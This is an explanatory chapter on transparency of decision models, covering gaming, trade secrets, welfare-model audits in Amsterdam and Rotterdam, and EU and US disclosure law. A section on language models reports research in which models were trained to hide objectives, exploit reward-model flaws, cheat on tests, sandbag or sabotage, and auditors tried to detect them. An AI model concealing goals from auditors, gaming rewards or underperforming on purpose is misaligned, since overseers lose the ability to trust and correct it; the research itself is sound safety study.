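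A bank doesn't need a complicated model to encourage improvement. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved in *Designing Evaluation Rules That Are Robust to Strategic Behavior* that if any reasonable rule can get people to improve rather than game the system, a simple linear rule can too.

On the bank's three-line scorecard, the condition about missed payments is the closest to a causal feature, since someone who starts paying on time to qualify is probably becoming a safer borrower. An applicant could meet the debt condition by paying off a loan, which is an improvement, or by moving it into a partner's name, which is gaming. The employment condition might keep people in a job they would otherwise leave for a better-paid one. The bank would need to know which response is most common before it could say whether publishing the scorecard helps or hurts.

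### Whose interests secrecy serves

A bank that cites gaming as its reason for secrecy may have other reasons too. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, analyse this conflict of interest. In a principal-agent problem, an agent acts on behalf of a principal but has interests of its own, and the principal can't see everything the agent does. The paper treats public bodies, and to some degree private firms, as agents of the public when they make consequential decisions. The secrecy that stops applicants from gaming a system can also hide that the system is biased or careless.

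They argue that disclosure seriously increases harmful gaming only if four conditions all hold:

1. The features are imperfect enough stand-ins for what the decision-maker wants to know that people can exploit the difference.
2. The disclosure concerns characteristics that people can change.
3. Changing them costs less than the better decision is worth.
4. The change makes people look more eligible without making them so.

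Age fails the second condition because an applicant can't change it, and paying debts on time fails the fourth. Applicants also can't alter the system's objective, its training data or the type of model, so the bank can describe these without inviting gaming. Cofone and Strandburg add that in a complex system, people may not be able to work out which changes would help them. If the bank published both models, applicants would therefore find the scorecard easier to game than the 500 trees, for the same reason they would find it easier to check.

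Where gaming is a real risk, Cofone and Strandburg weigh it against the benefits of disclosure, which lets people correct errors, improve their eligibility and expose discrimination, and lets the public judge whether the system works. They propose first disclosing a system's error profile, which is its rate of each kind of error for each group of people. This reveals neither the rule nor any trade secret. If the rates differed greatly between groups, or one kind of error was much more common than another, there would be a presumption in favour of further disclosure, and the decision-maker would have to justify the pattern or reveal more.

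This is a sensible way to shift the burden of proof, but it is harder to apply in lending than in some other fields. The mistake that matters most to refused applicants is turning away someone who would have repaid, and a bank's error profile leaves this out unless the bank lends, as a test, to some applicants it would otherwise refuse.

### Trade secrets and personal data

Firms also argue that competitors would copy a published model, so nobody would pay to develop one. This argument is strongest for a vendor that sells the same product to many customers, especially if the model is a short scorecard that a rival could easily copy. Cofone and Strandburg find it much weaker for public bodies. When a government builds its own system, the public has already paid for the work, and when it orders a custom system, the contract price can cover the cost of development.

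They also point out that the usual limits on trade secrets hardly apply to decision systems. Competitors can normally uncover a secret by buying the product and taking it apart, or by inventing it independently, but each applicant sees only one decision, and the decision-maker may be the only one with the data needed to build the model. The secret can therefore last much longer than its owner needs to recover the investment. Buyers often can't judge the quality of such a system even after using it, so secrecy may let a vendor profit from a bad product.

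The privacy argument is that explaining a rule may require an organisation to reveal the personal data it used. This is a good reason not to publish customers' files, but it rarely justifies hiding the rule. The scorecard's points and the bank's error rates for large groups don't identify anyone, and the bank can show applicants their own entries. Tabular foundation models are an exception, because nobody could reproduce their decisions without the bank's old files.

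These arguments allow the bank to disclose different information to different audiences, as Cofone and Strandburg recommend. The bank could publish its objectives, its error rates and a description of its training data, and show the weights that applicants could exploit only to a regulator or an auditor. An auditor's findings would then depend on the access it gets. This arrangement answers much of the case for secrecy, but it gives a refused applicant less than a published scorecard would, because an auditor may confirm that the rule is sound without opening her file.

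## Audits with different levels of access

The problems an auditor can find in the bank's model depend on what the bank hands over. The lowest level of access is a list of past decisions. If the list includes each applicant's sex, the auditor can compare refusal rates for men and women, but can't tell whether the refused women would have repaid.

With query access, the auditor can also submit invented files and record the results. Auditors usually call this black-box access, even when the model is a readable scorecard. White-box access also lets the auditor inspect the model's inner workings. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) uses "outside-the-box access" for access to information about how an organisation built and uses the model, such as its training data and internal test results.

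| What the auditor gets | What the auditor can find out | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Past outputs | Whether the model refuses one group more often | Whether the refusals were right; how the model treats new kinds of case |
| Queries | Whether changing one entry changes the result | Faults that nobody thought to test for; the developers' reasons |
| The model's inner workings | Which features or concepts the model uses, if anyone can read them | How often the model is wrong about real people |
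| Training data and development records | Missing groups, doubtful labels, the goal that the developers set | How the finished model behaves |
| Outcome records | Error rates for each group | Why the errors occur; outcomes for people to whom nobody lent |

Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, argue that every auditor should at least be able to query the finished model. The same training data can produce many models that differ in accuracy and fairness, so an auditor can't tell from the data alone how a particular model behaves. A description of the training procedure has the same limitation, but it can reveal a bad decision early. Around 2017, Facebook's ranking program gave emoji reactions five times the weight of likes, which spread posts that made people angry. The company's data scientists found the problem in 2019, and Cen and Alur suggest that an earlier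 audit of the program's objectives might have led Facebook to reconsider them.

Queries are also cheap, reveal few trade secrets and work the same way on any type of model the bank uses. But they can't show what the developers intended, which often matters in law. Casper and colleagues add that a developer who knows the test cases can adjust the model to pass them.

### Smart Check in Amsterdam

The city of Amsterdam began designing Smart Check in 2019 to select welfare applications for investigation. Investigators can demand bank statements, summon applicants and visit their homes. According to the city's figures, more than half of their investigations of applications found no wrongdoing. The city wanted to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of cases.

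The model was an explainable boosting machine, an additive model with one curve per feature. The city trained it on 3,400 past investigations. It used 15 features, including the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses, but not gender, nationality or age. It flagged every application that scored above 0.56.

The city consulted widely, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). Its data protection officer, a municipal privacy commission and the consultancy Deloitte approved the project, but the Participation Council, a 15-member advisory body that included welfare recipients, did not. The council's comments led the city to use fewer features and drop age. In March 2022 the council asked the city to abandon the experiment, arguing that the model was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications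 were fraudulent, but the city went ahead. The council could question officials and pass judgement, but it couldn't impose the consequences that Bovens considers essential to accountability.

The city then tested the model for bias. *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, a technical account by the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports, gives these results for the first version.

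| Measure | Non-Dutch applicants | Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share whom the model flagged | 53.0% | 34.6% |
| Share whom the model wrongly flagged | 17.7% | 13.7% |
| Share flagged among those who did not need investigating | 43.9% | 25.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 33.3% | 39.6% |

An auditor can calculate the first row from the model's outputs and each applicant's nationality. The other rows also require a record of which applications deserved investigation, and the last row shows a disparity in the opposite direction. Non-Dutch applicants whose applications did not deserve investigation were more likely to be flagged than their Dutch counterparts, but flags on Dutch applicants were more often wrong. Both can be true because officials judged that a larger share of non-Dutch applications deserved investigation (about 60% against 47%, as the table implies).

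The city chose the second row as its measure of fairness because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. By that measure, the model was about 30% more likely to wrongly flag a non-Dutch applicant than a Dutch one, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag someone with a non-Western nationality as someone with a Western one. It also wrongly flagged men more often than women. The city ran the same test on its caseworkers, which few organisations do, and found that they had the opposite bias, against women and Dutch nationals.

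"Wrongly" here means that an official disagreed with the model. The city admitted that its labels were open to subjective interpretation, so if officials judged one group more harshly, the outcome records would contain their prejudice too.

### Reweighting and the pilot

To correct the bias, the city changed how much each past case counted in training. A made-up example with 100 people in each group shows how this works.

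| Group | Deserved investigation | Weight of each | Did not deserve it | Weight of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Western nationality | 40 | 1.25 | 60 | 0.83 |
| Non-Western nationality | 60 | 0.83 | 40 | 1.25 |

With these weights, each group counts as 50 cases that deserved investigation and 50 that did not. A feature that is merely more common among non-Western applicants no longer helps predict the label, so training gives it less influence.

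On the city's test data, reweighting almost eliminated the gap in how often Western and non-Western applicants were wrongly flagged. But the gap in the share of flags that were wrong grew, probably because the model now needed stronger evidence to flag non-Western applicants, whose flags had already been right more often. The model had also been more likely to wrongly flag full-time parents than other people, and reweighting widened that gap. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, warned that balancing nationalities would not guarantee fairness to migrant women, for example.

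The city considered the results good enough for a pilot on real applications in 2023. Sources give different dates for the pilot. Lighthouse Reports dates it to June to August, the city's *Researchworthiness* entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register gives April to July, and the Pulitzer Center reports that officials had planned to start in March. The Pulitzer Center also describes caseworkers screening the same applications in parallel, but Lighthouse Reports found that the model completely replaced that first screening, which would have left the city with no simultaneous human results to compare with the model's.

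In the pilot, which covered nearly 1,600 applications, the bias reversed. The model was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones. Investigations increased instead of falling, and the model was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed investigation.

Lighthouse Reports attributes the extra investigations to a threshold that was too low. More than half of the training cases deserved investigation, but caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of people. Suppose a score of 0.56 means a 56% chance that an application deserves investigation, in data where half of them do. If only 7% do, the odds fall to (0.56/0.44) × (0.07/0.93), a chance of about 9%. The city could have fixed this by raising the threshold.

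The reversed bias is harder to explain, and some of it may have been due to chance. If the model had wrongly flagged 10% of 800 men and 12.2% of 800 women, the gap of 2.2 percentage points would have had a standard error of about 1.6 points. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about another year of testing but conceded that the city could not "definitely" rule out discrimination.

In late November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the official responsible for social affairs, told the city council that he had stopped the pilot. (Another Lighthouse Reports page, *The Limits of Ethical AI*, dates the end of the project to autumn 2024.) He later said that he would have found a biased model very difficult to justify and that parties would rightly have criticised him. Having to answer to elected politicians therefore seems to have influenced the decision, although the council had learned of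 the project only in March 2023. The city estimated that the project cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. It went back to using caseworkers, despite the bias it had found in their decisions.

The city's register entry, last changed in September 2025, lists Smart Check as out of use. But it still includes the pre-pilot claims that the model treats groups more equally and selects applications better than staff do. Readers of the entry would not learn that the pilot contradicted both claims.

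### How reporters audited it

The city gave reporters its code, its documentation and several versions of the model soon after they asked, but European data protection law barred it from sharing individual applicants' records. The reporters therefore wrote tests, and city staff ran them on the real data and returned only totals. These were counts of correct and incorrect flags for applicants grouped in eight ways, such as by gender or citizenship. They covered the training, pre-pilot and pilot data, before and after reweighting.

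This protected applicants' privacy but required the reporters to trust the city, which could have invented the numbers. Lighthouse Reports saw no sign of that, and the results largely matched the city's internal reports. More seriously, the city could not fully reproduce its own work. It couldn't recreate its original split of the data into training and test cases, and some figures for the reweighted model differed from those in its published bias report by more than rounding error. The conclusions stayed the same, but an auditor with direct access to the records would have had a better chance of finding out why the figures differed.

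The readable model helped modestly by letting reporters see how each feature changed the score and build a hypothetical applicant to test it. But the Participation Council objected to the choice of features and the purpose of the system, both of which a city can also publish for an opaque model. The curves alone couldn't show bias against women or Dutch nationals, because neither gender nor nationality was a feature. Finding that bias also required knowing how the 15 features varied between groups and which flags were mistaken. Outcome records revealed that the bias had reversed, but Lighthouse Reports could not establish why, even with the curves.

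### Rotterdam's 500 trees

Rotterdam's welfare model was much harder to read. It was an ensemble of 500 decision trees with 315 features, including age, gender, language skills and caseworkers' comments on people's appearance. From 2017 to 2021, the city used it to rank its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients, and investigated about 1,000 of the highest-ranked people in an average year.

*Suspicion Machines Methodology*, by Braun, Constantaras and colleagues, describes how Lighthouse Reports obtained the model file after nearly two years of requests. The city refused to release the training data but sent charts of it in a web file, and reporters found the underlying records in the file's code. The records included no names or information about who had committed fraud.

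The reporters tested one feature at a time:

1. They made two copies of the records and set everyone's gender to male in one and to female in the other, leaving all other entries unchanged.
2. They ran the model on both copies.
3. They counted how many people in each copy scored above the cut-off for the riskiest tenth.

When the reporters changed only gender, records were 1.25 times as likely to exceed the cut-off if they described women rather than men. Poor Dutch, which several features measured, made a record about 2.2 times as likely to exceed it. In the original records, parents were over-represented in the high-risk group by a factor of 1.7, but when the reporters made everyone a parent of one child, the factor was only 1.09. Most of the difference therefore came from other features that vary with parenthood. As with SHAP, some altered records may describe people who are unlikely to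 exist. The reporters repeated the tests on artificial records in case the training records had skewed the results, and the findings were mostly similar.

The training records revealed a fault that querying the model would not have revealed. Age affected the score more than any other feature, and being young raised it, but the model had learned this from records that included only 52 people under 27. A representative sample would have contained about 880.

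Without data on outcomes, however, the reporters could not calculate error rates by group, which Amsterdam had done. They could show that the model flagged women more often, but not whether it wrongly flagged them more often.

Rotterdam's code included a script for checking whether the model over-selected people by gender, age, district or relationship status, but the city confirmed that it had not used the script. The city also told the reporters it had suspended the model after similar internal assessments found bias it could not remove. The Rainforest Journalism Fund attributes the 2021 pause to outside auditors, who had warned that some of the data could produce biased results and that residents couldn't tell whether the model had flagged them.

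The reporters could audit the model despite the complexity of its 500 trees, because they could run it on as many altered records as they liked. An additive model would have saved them work by showing the effects of gender and language directly. But outsiders could not have tested either kind of model so thoroughly without the model file and realistic records.

### A language model with a hidden objective

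An auditor can change each of a welfare model's 315 features in turn, but can't try every question people might ask a language model. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic tested whether auditors could find a fault planted in a language model. Developers often train a language model with a reward model, a program that scores its answers. The researchers trained a language model to exploit about fifty supposed flaws in reward models, for instance by recommending films when nobody had asked for any, and to conceal this objective. They then asked four teams who did not know the objective to investigate the model.

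Three of the four teams found the objective (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, *AuditBench*, 2026). Four attempts are too few to measure the value of each kind of access, and a team that has learned the answer can't try again. Anthropic therefore repeated the exercise with AI agents as auditors in *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents*. A single agent found the objective 13% of the time, and pooling the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. The most useful tools were those for reading the model's hidden states and searching its training data. The researchers had used this exercise to develop the agents, so the agents may succeed less often on other models.

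*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) presents a similar model that anyone can study. After the researchers trained it to resist questioning, two ways of querying it almost never revealed its objective, whereas the same methods had worked in 1.2% and 11.4% of attempts on the original model. Using a sparse autoencoder, the researchers found an internal feature that became active when the model exploited the supposed flaws. But the feature also responded to chemistry and other technical subjects, and they did not know whether it would have led an auditor to the objective.

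*AuditBench* is a broader test with 56 models. The researchers planted each of 14 behaviours, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country, using four training methods. An AI auditor investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools and succeeded if any of its ten final guesses was right.

| Auditor's tools | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat and automatically generated passages for the model to continue | 58.0% |
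| Chat and automatically generated openings that the model's answer must start with | 51.6% |
| Chat and changes to hidden states meant to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

The best tools needed only queries, although an ordinary chat window doesn't offer them. Tools that used the model's inner workings helped most with models trained on documents about the planted behaviour and then given the weaker training against confession. For these models, they raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. For the hardest models, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

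Sheshadri and colleagues found that the auditor often failed to use good evidence. One model cheated on programming tasks by writing code that worked only for the test cases. A sparse autoencoder revealed features related to programming competitions, but the auditor then asked general questions about puzzles and coding. The tool for making models more honest caused models to admit faults they didn't have, and the auditor followed these false leads. The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model by late-2026 standards, so a stronger one might make better use of the same tools.

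Human auditors can also fail even with access to a model's inner workings. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) reports that a team looking for models that hid their abilities correctly classified one of five, and two of five once it could also train them. In another experiment, Anthropic found that its automated auditor identified only one of three sabotaging models, and that a person had to read some transcripts to catch the other two.

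### Whether queries are enough

Casper and colleagues still favor giving auditors more than query access, because queries can reveal failures but no practical number of them can prove that there are none. For example, an auditor may want to know whether a language model changes its answers to please conservative or liberal users. Even after a thousand even-handed answers, the next one could be slanted. The auditor would have much stronger evidence that the model doesn't do this if its hidden states contained no trace of the user's politics. With access to the weights, an auditor can also calculate which small changes to an input are most likely to make the model fail, or train the model further to see whether a harmful ability returns.

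The *AuditBench* results weaken the assumption that more access leads to more findings, but they don't refute this argument, because an auditor with full access can also use the query tools. Full access also takes more work. Cen and Alur point out that an audit designed around a model's internal structure may need redoing when the developer changes that structure, while a standard set of queries can be reused. They would start with query access and add whatever else a particular question requires. For a welfare model, that would usually mean adding outcome records before weights.

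Developers also object that auditors could leak a model or help competitors copy it. Casper and colleagues propose several safeguards. Auditors could work on the developer's premises, as international inspectors do at nuclear sites, or sign confidentiality agreements like those that bind financial auditors. They could also run their analyses through an interface that never releases the weights, or write tests on a mock version of the model and data for the developer to run on the real ones. Amsterdam's arrangement with the reporters resembled this last option. The drawback of both is that the organisation under audit produces the results.

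Casper and colleagues warn that a weak audit can give the public false confidence, so auditors should state what access they had. They also expect developers to keep restricting access unless the law requires more, because a thorough audit could expose poor performance and lead to lawsuits.

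## Legal duties to disclose at each layer of transparency

The law largely determines what the bank discloses to auditors, regulators and refused applicants. In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has given people rights over their personal data since 2018. The AI Act of 2024 adds duties for high-risk AI systems, including those that assess people for loans, jobs or welfare benefits. It distinguishes the provider, which develops a system, from the deployer, which uses it, and a bank that builds and uses its own model is both.

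Together, the two laws reach all five layers of transparency, although many of the AI Act's duties have not started yet.

| Layer of transparency | What a European lender or its supplier must disclose | Who receives it | What the recipient can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | Instructions for interpreting the output; the system's general logic | The deployer; regulators on request | Use the system properly; order corrections |
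| The single decision | The applicant's data; how the system used them | The applicant | Correct the data, contest the decision, complain, sue |
| Development and testing | Data sources, design choices, test results | Regulators on request | Investigate, order corrections |
| Use in the organisation | An impact assessment; logs on request | Regulators | Check the bank's safeguards |
| The public record | An entry in an EU database | Anyone | Learn that the system exists and who supplies it |

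### When a credit score counts as a decision

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision affects them significantly. A lender, for example, may still automate such a decision if a contract requires it, the applicant explicitly consents or a law authorises it. In the first two cases, the applicant can give her point of view, contest the result and ask for a person to intervene. Article 15 entitles her to see her data and, for these automated decisions, "meaningful information about the logic involved".

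A credit score counts as a decision based "solely" on automated processing if the agency's clients, such as banks, give it a determining role in granting credit, as the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) explained in its press release on *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). In that case, usually known as the SCHUFA case, a bank had refused someone a loan. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, told the applicant her score and outlined its method, but kept the details secret. It argued that it only calculated scores and that the bank made the decision. If the court had accepted this argument, the applicant would have had no one to ask, because the agency would have owed her no explanation and the bank wouldn't have known how the agency had calculated the score.

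National courts have to judge whether a score played a determining role. Having a loan officer sign each refusal might not protect a bank if its records showed that officers almost never departed from the score.

### A phone contract for ten euros a month

The SCHUFA ruling left open what an explanation must contain, a question the CJEU answered in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A phone company had refused a customer, CK, a mobile contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found her not creditworthy. The agency told CK that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight. According to the Viennese court that handled the case, the information she received, including a score, suggested very good credit.

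The Viennese court appointed an expert, who listed the minimum that CK would need:

1. the personal data that the agency had used about her;
2. the mathematical formula behind the score;
3. the value that the formula gave her for each factor;
4. the ranges within which different entries received the same value.

To let her check the answers, the expert also wanted the agency to list the scores it had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

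The CJEU did not adopt this list. It held that Article 15 gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, and neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets that standard. The agency cannot use the complexity of its calculations as an excuse for not explaining them. The court suggested it might be enough to tell CK how far a change in her data would have led to a different result.

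That suggestion is a counterfactual explanation, which a bank can truthfully provide even for its 500-tree model. The bank would not comply by publishing the trees, because an applicant could not follow them. If it used the three-line scorecard, it could simply send the applicant the card and her three entries.

A bank that uses LIME or SHAP could have trouble explaining the procedure "actually applied", since these methods can give several different accounts of the same refusal. The CJEU did not rule on any particular explanation method. But if the bank gave an applicant a plausible reason that had not affected the result, it would be hard to argue that it had explained the procedure it actually applied.

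The ruling also limits the use of trade secrets as a reason to withhold information. Austrian law generally denied people access to their data if access would reveal a business secret. The CJEU held that a country can't decide this in advance for every case. A company that claims secrecy must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the applicant may see. The same procedure applies to other customers' data, such as the scores the expert wanted for comparison. An applicant may therefore have to trust the authority or court to check the explanation, but it can compare the explanation with the real calculation.

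### Decisions in which a person takes part

The GDPR's right to an explanation is weaker when a loan officer has a real say in the decision. Article 86 of the AI Act is meant to cover more of these cases. Under the European Commission's text of the article, people can ask the deployer to explain the AI system's role in the procedure and "the main elements of the decision taken". The decision must be based on the output of a listed high-risk system, but it need not be fully automated. It must also have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

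The Commission's original proposal for the AI Act did not include the right to explanation now in Article 86, according to *On the relative importance of the AI Act right to explanation* (2024) by AlgoSoc, a research programme on algorithms and society. BEUC, a federation of consumer groups that campaigned for the right, argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that the explanation must enable consumers to challenge a decision effectively. Article 86 does not set that requirement. A bank might name the model's score and the loan officer's review as the main elements of a decision without telling the applicant which entry to dispute. The article also applies only where other EU law does not already provide the right, so the GDPR still governs fully automated refusals.

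### Dates after the 2026 amendments

Article 86 also has a timing problem. The AI Act's main rules for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026, but technical standards were late and several countries had not set up enforcement authorities. In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council postponed the rules in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also called the Digital Omnibus on AI.

| Date | What starts |
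|---|---|
| 2 December 2027 | Main rules for listed high-risk uses, such as credit scoring, hiring and welfare |
| 2 August 2028 | Main rules for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

The postponement covers Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, which define high-risk systems and set the duties of providers and deployers. Article 86 is in a different chapter, and the amendments did not move its starting date, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's page on *Article 86* gives as 2 August 2026. The Article 86 right seems to help nobody yet, though, because under the amended Article 111 the Act applies to high-risk systems already in service before the main rules start only if their design changes significantly afterwards.

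A bank that introduces its 500-tree model in November 2027 could therefore stay outside these rules for years, while a bank that introduces the same model a month later could not. Regulators and courts will have to decide whether retraining the model on newer loans counts as a significant change in design. In the meantime, the GDPR applies to both banks.

### American refusal letters

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to send refused applicants an adverse-action notice, which either gives the specific reasons or says that they can ask for them. The duty applies whether a person or a model made the decision, so it does not depend on the decision being "solely" automated. But applicants are entitled to less explanation than in Europe. The lender has to name the main reasons, such as "length of employment", and does not have to explain how they lowered the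 score or what change would have been enough for approval.

An applicant can use the letter to spot a mistake in her file, but not to work out whether ten more months in her job would help. For the 500-tree model, the bank also needs a post-hoc method to pick the main reasons, and those reasons may change when the bank retrains the model or just repeats the calculation.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the regulator responsible for these notices, warned in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) that a model's complexity does not excuse a lender from giving reasons. The law firm Cooley explained in *CFPB Warns Complex Consumer Credit Decision Models May Violate ECOA* (2022) that using a model may be illegal if it is so complex that the lender cannot say why it refused someone. In a second circular, released in 2023, the CFPB said that lenders could not just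 tick the nearest reason on its checklist of sample reasons if that reason did not accurately describe why they had refused the applicant.

The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*. The withdrawal did not change the statute or its implementing regulation, so American lenders must still give specific and accurate reasons. But applicants can no longer rely on the regulator's clear statement that an opaque model is no defence, and must base that argument on the statute itself.

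### What regulators see of the model and its development

From December 2027, the EU's AI Act will require more information about credit models, but applicants won't receive most of it. Under *Article 13*, providers must make high-risk systems transparent enough for deployers to interpret their output and use it appropriately. The instructions must give the system's purpose, its accuracy, the known circumstances in which it may cause harm and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups.

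The duty concerns the model's output, not its workings. Instructions that explain what a 23% risk of default means, and when the estimate is unreliable, may satisfy it even if nobody can follow the 500 trees. The provider has to describe features that help explain an output only "where applicable". If a bank builds its own model, one department gives the instructions to another.

The provider must also write technical documentation covering the system's general logic, the main design choices, the origin of the training data and the test results. This is much of what Cobbe and colleagues wanted organisations to record. Regulators can request the documentation and, under the Act as adopted in 2024, the source code if testing has not settled whether a system complies. But no outsider has to read it before the bank launches a credit model. Among the listed uses, only biometric systems such as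 face recognition can require assessment by an independent body. Providers of the others check their own compliance.

The European Parliament and Council made two changes to these rules in 2026. The Act already let small and medium-sized companies provide the documentation in a simplified form, and the amendments extended this option to somewhat larger ones. Bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality authorities, now request documents from the regulator that supervises AI products, and the regulator must get them from the company if necessary.

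A third change could make testing for discrimination easier. A bank can't compare error rates between ethnic groups unless it knows who belongs to which group, and the GDPR restricts the use of such data. The new Article 4a lets providers and deployers use sensitive data to detect and correct bias when other data would not be enough, provided they protect the data and delete them afterwards. It does not oblige deployers to look for bias, and it forbids them to let other parties access the data. An outside auditor who relied on this article would have to write tests for the organisation to run, as the reporters did in Amsterdam.

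### Duties for the people who use the model

The AI Act's rules on human oversight are based on the assumption that people can catch a model's mistakes if they have suitable tools and training. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that overseers can understand the systems' limitations, interpret their output and overrule them. Overseers must also be able to "remain aware" of the tendency to rely too much on the system.

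Experiments on overreliance give reason to doubt that Article 14's oversight requirements will be enough. In one trial, heat maps did little to protect clinicians from a biased model. Article 14 does not specify what share of errors overseers must catch, so a bank could comply by training its officers and giving them an override button, without ever testing whether they notice a deliberately faulty file.

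Deployers must also keep the system's logs for at least six months. Six months is long enough to investigate most complaints but too short to find out which borrowers will default. Other laws may require banks to keep records longer.

Under *Article 27*, public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and firms that use AI for credit scoring or for life and health insurance must assess a system's effect on fundamental rights before they first use it. The assessment has six parts:

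1. how the organisation will use the system;
2. how long and how often it will do so;
3. which groups of people the system may affect;
4. what harm those groups may suffer;
5. how people will oversee the system;
6. what the organisation will do if the harm occurs, including how it will handle complaints.

The deployer then reports the results to the regulator. It does not have to send them to applicants or consult applicants about them. Amsterdam consulted welfare recipients about Smart Check and tested the model for bias, which is more than Article 27 would have required. Even so, the city did not learn until the pilot that the bias had reversed. Article 27 requires the deployer to update the assessment during use only if it "considers" that something in the assessment has changed, so an organisation that does not monitor its model may never have to update its assessment.

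The AI Act sets fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for breaching most of the duties of providers and deployers, but not for breaching Articles 27 or 86. National law has to set the consequences for those breaches, so they may vary between countries.

### The EU database

The public will get its information from an EU database of high-risk systems. *Article 49*, as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, requires providers to register a listed system before they sell it or put it into service. The European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* about the database says that public authorities must also register their use of such a system, but private deployers need not. A bank would therefore have to register a credit model it built itself, but if it bought the model, only the supplier would appear in the database.

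An entry gives the system's purpose and a short description of its data and logic, and public authorities add a summary of their impact assessment. A journalist could use the entry to find out which city uses a welfare model and then ask for the error rates, but the refused applicant would learn nothing from it about her own file. New York City's hiring law instead requires employers to publish the results of a yearly bias audit.

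Many of the systems people would most want to know about are harder to find. The European Commission says in *High-Risk AI Systems Database*, a trial version of the website, that only supervisory authorities can see some security-related entries. The registration form also exempts police, migration and border systems from several questions, as the civil liberties group Statewatch marks in its copy, *Annex II*.

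The 2026 amendments also reduced the information that providers must register about systems exempt from the high-risk rules. A provider may conclude that its system poses no significant risk even though it falls within a listed use, for instance because it performs only a narrow preparatory task. The provider must still register the system and name the exemption, but the European Parliament and Council removed the requirements to summarise its grounds and list the countries it sells in. The regulator can still request the full reasoning. Outsiders can see that a company has exempted itself, but they can no longer read its argument and object to it.

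### General-purpose and frontier models

The developer of a language model can't say in advance which decisions people will use it for, so laws on these models mostly require information about training data and severe risks. Since August 2025, the AI Act has required developers of new general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. Developers of older models have until August 2027. Under the European Commission's template, developers must list the main data collections and the web domains that supplied the most text. A newspaper can use the summary to check whether a developer copied heavily from its site, but not whether the training data included a particular article.

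California's AB 2013 has required a similar summary for generative AI systems since January 2026. Developers must describe where their data came from, whether it includes copyrighted or personal material, and when they collected it. The summary only has to be high-level, so two developers could both comply while revealing very different amounts of information.

Another Californian law, SB 53, also took effect in January 2026. It covers frontier models, which it defines as those trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. With each new frontier model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators took part. They must report serious safety incidents to the state's emergency office, normally within 15 days, and may owe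 up to $1 million for each violation. They can remove trade secrets from these documents but must describe what kind of information they removed and why.

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is similar but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. It is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

None of these laws gives an outside auditor a general right to examine a model. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence deals with auditing more directly, but it is voluntary. President Trump and the participating companies signed it on 29 September. *What's In A Name?* (Arnold & Porter, 2026) describes the federal policy that accompanied it. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors and form internal safety teams by 31 December 2026 (*Trump's AI task force sets deadline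 for external auditor*). Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

The companies are therefore due to hire their auditors before those standards exist. How much the audits reveal will depend on the access each company grants, as it did in the audits of welfare models. SB 53 is narrower because it does not require an outside audit, but the state's attorney general can sue a developer for breaking it. The deadlines in the accord are only promises, so a company that misses one has not broken the law.

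### Whether individual rights are a remedy

Much of this law relies on individuals to ask questions and challenge the answers. Edwards and Veale (2017), in *Slave to the Algorithm?*, warned of a "transparency fallacy", in which a right to an explanation gives people only the illusion of a remedy. Most people lack the time, money and expertise to use an explanation. Someone who does use one may get the decision about them corrected while the system goes on treating others the same way. Edwards and Veale compared this with online privacy notices, which give users formal control over their data but which few people read.

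CK's case supports much of their argument, since few people would spend more than five years disputing a phone contract for €10 a month. The data protection authority took her side, and in October 2019 an Austrian court confirmed that the agency owed her more information. The city office responsible for enforcing that judgment then decided that the agency had done enough, although the agency had told her nothing further. She had to sue again, and the CJEU did not rule until February 2025.

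But her persistence also led to a rule that binds every lender in the EU, including those whose customers never ask for an explanation. An individual right can therefore change a whole system when a court sets a precedent, though it is a poor way to find a pattern such as the bias in Amsterdam's pilot.

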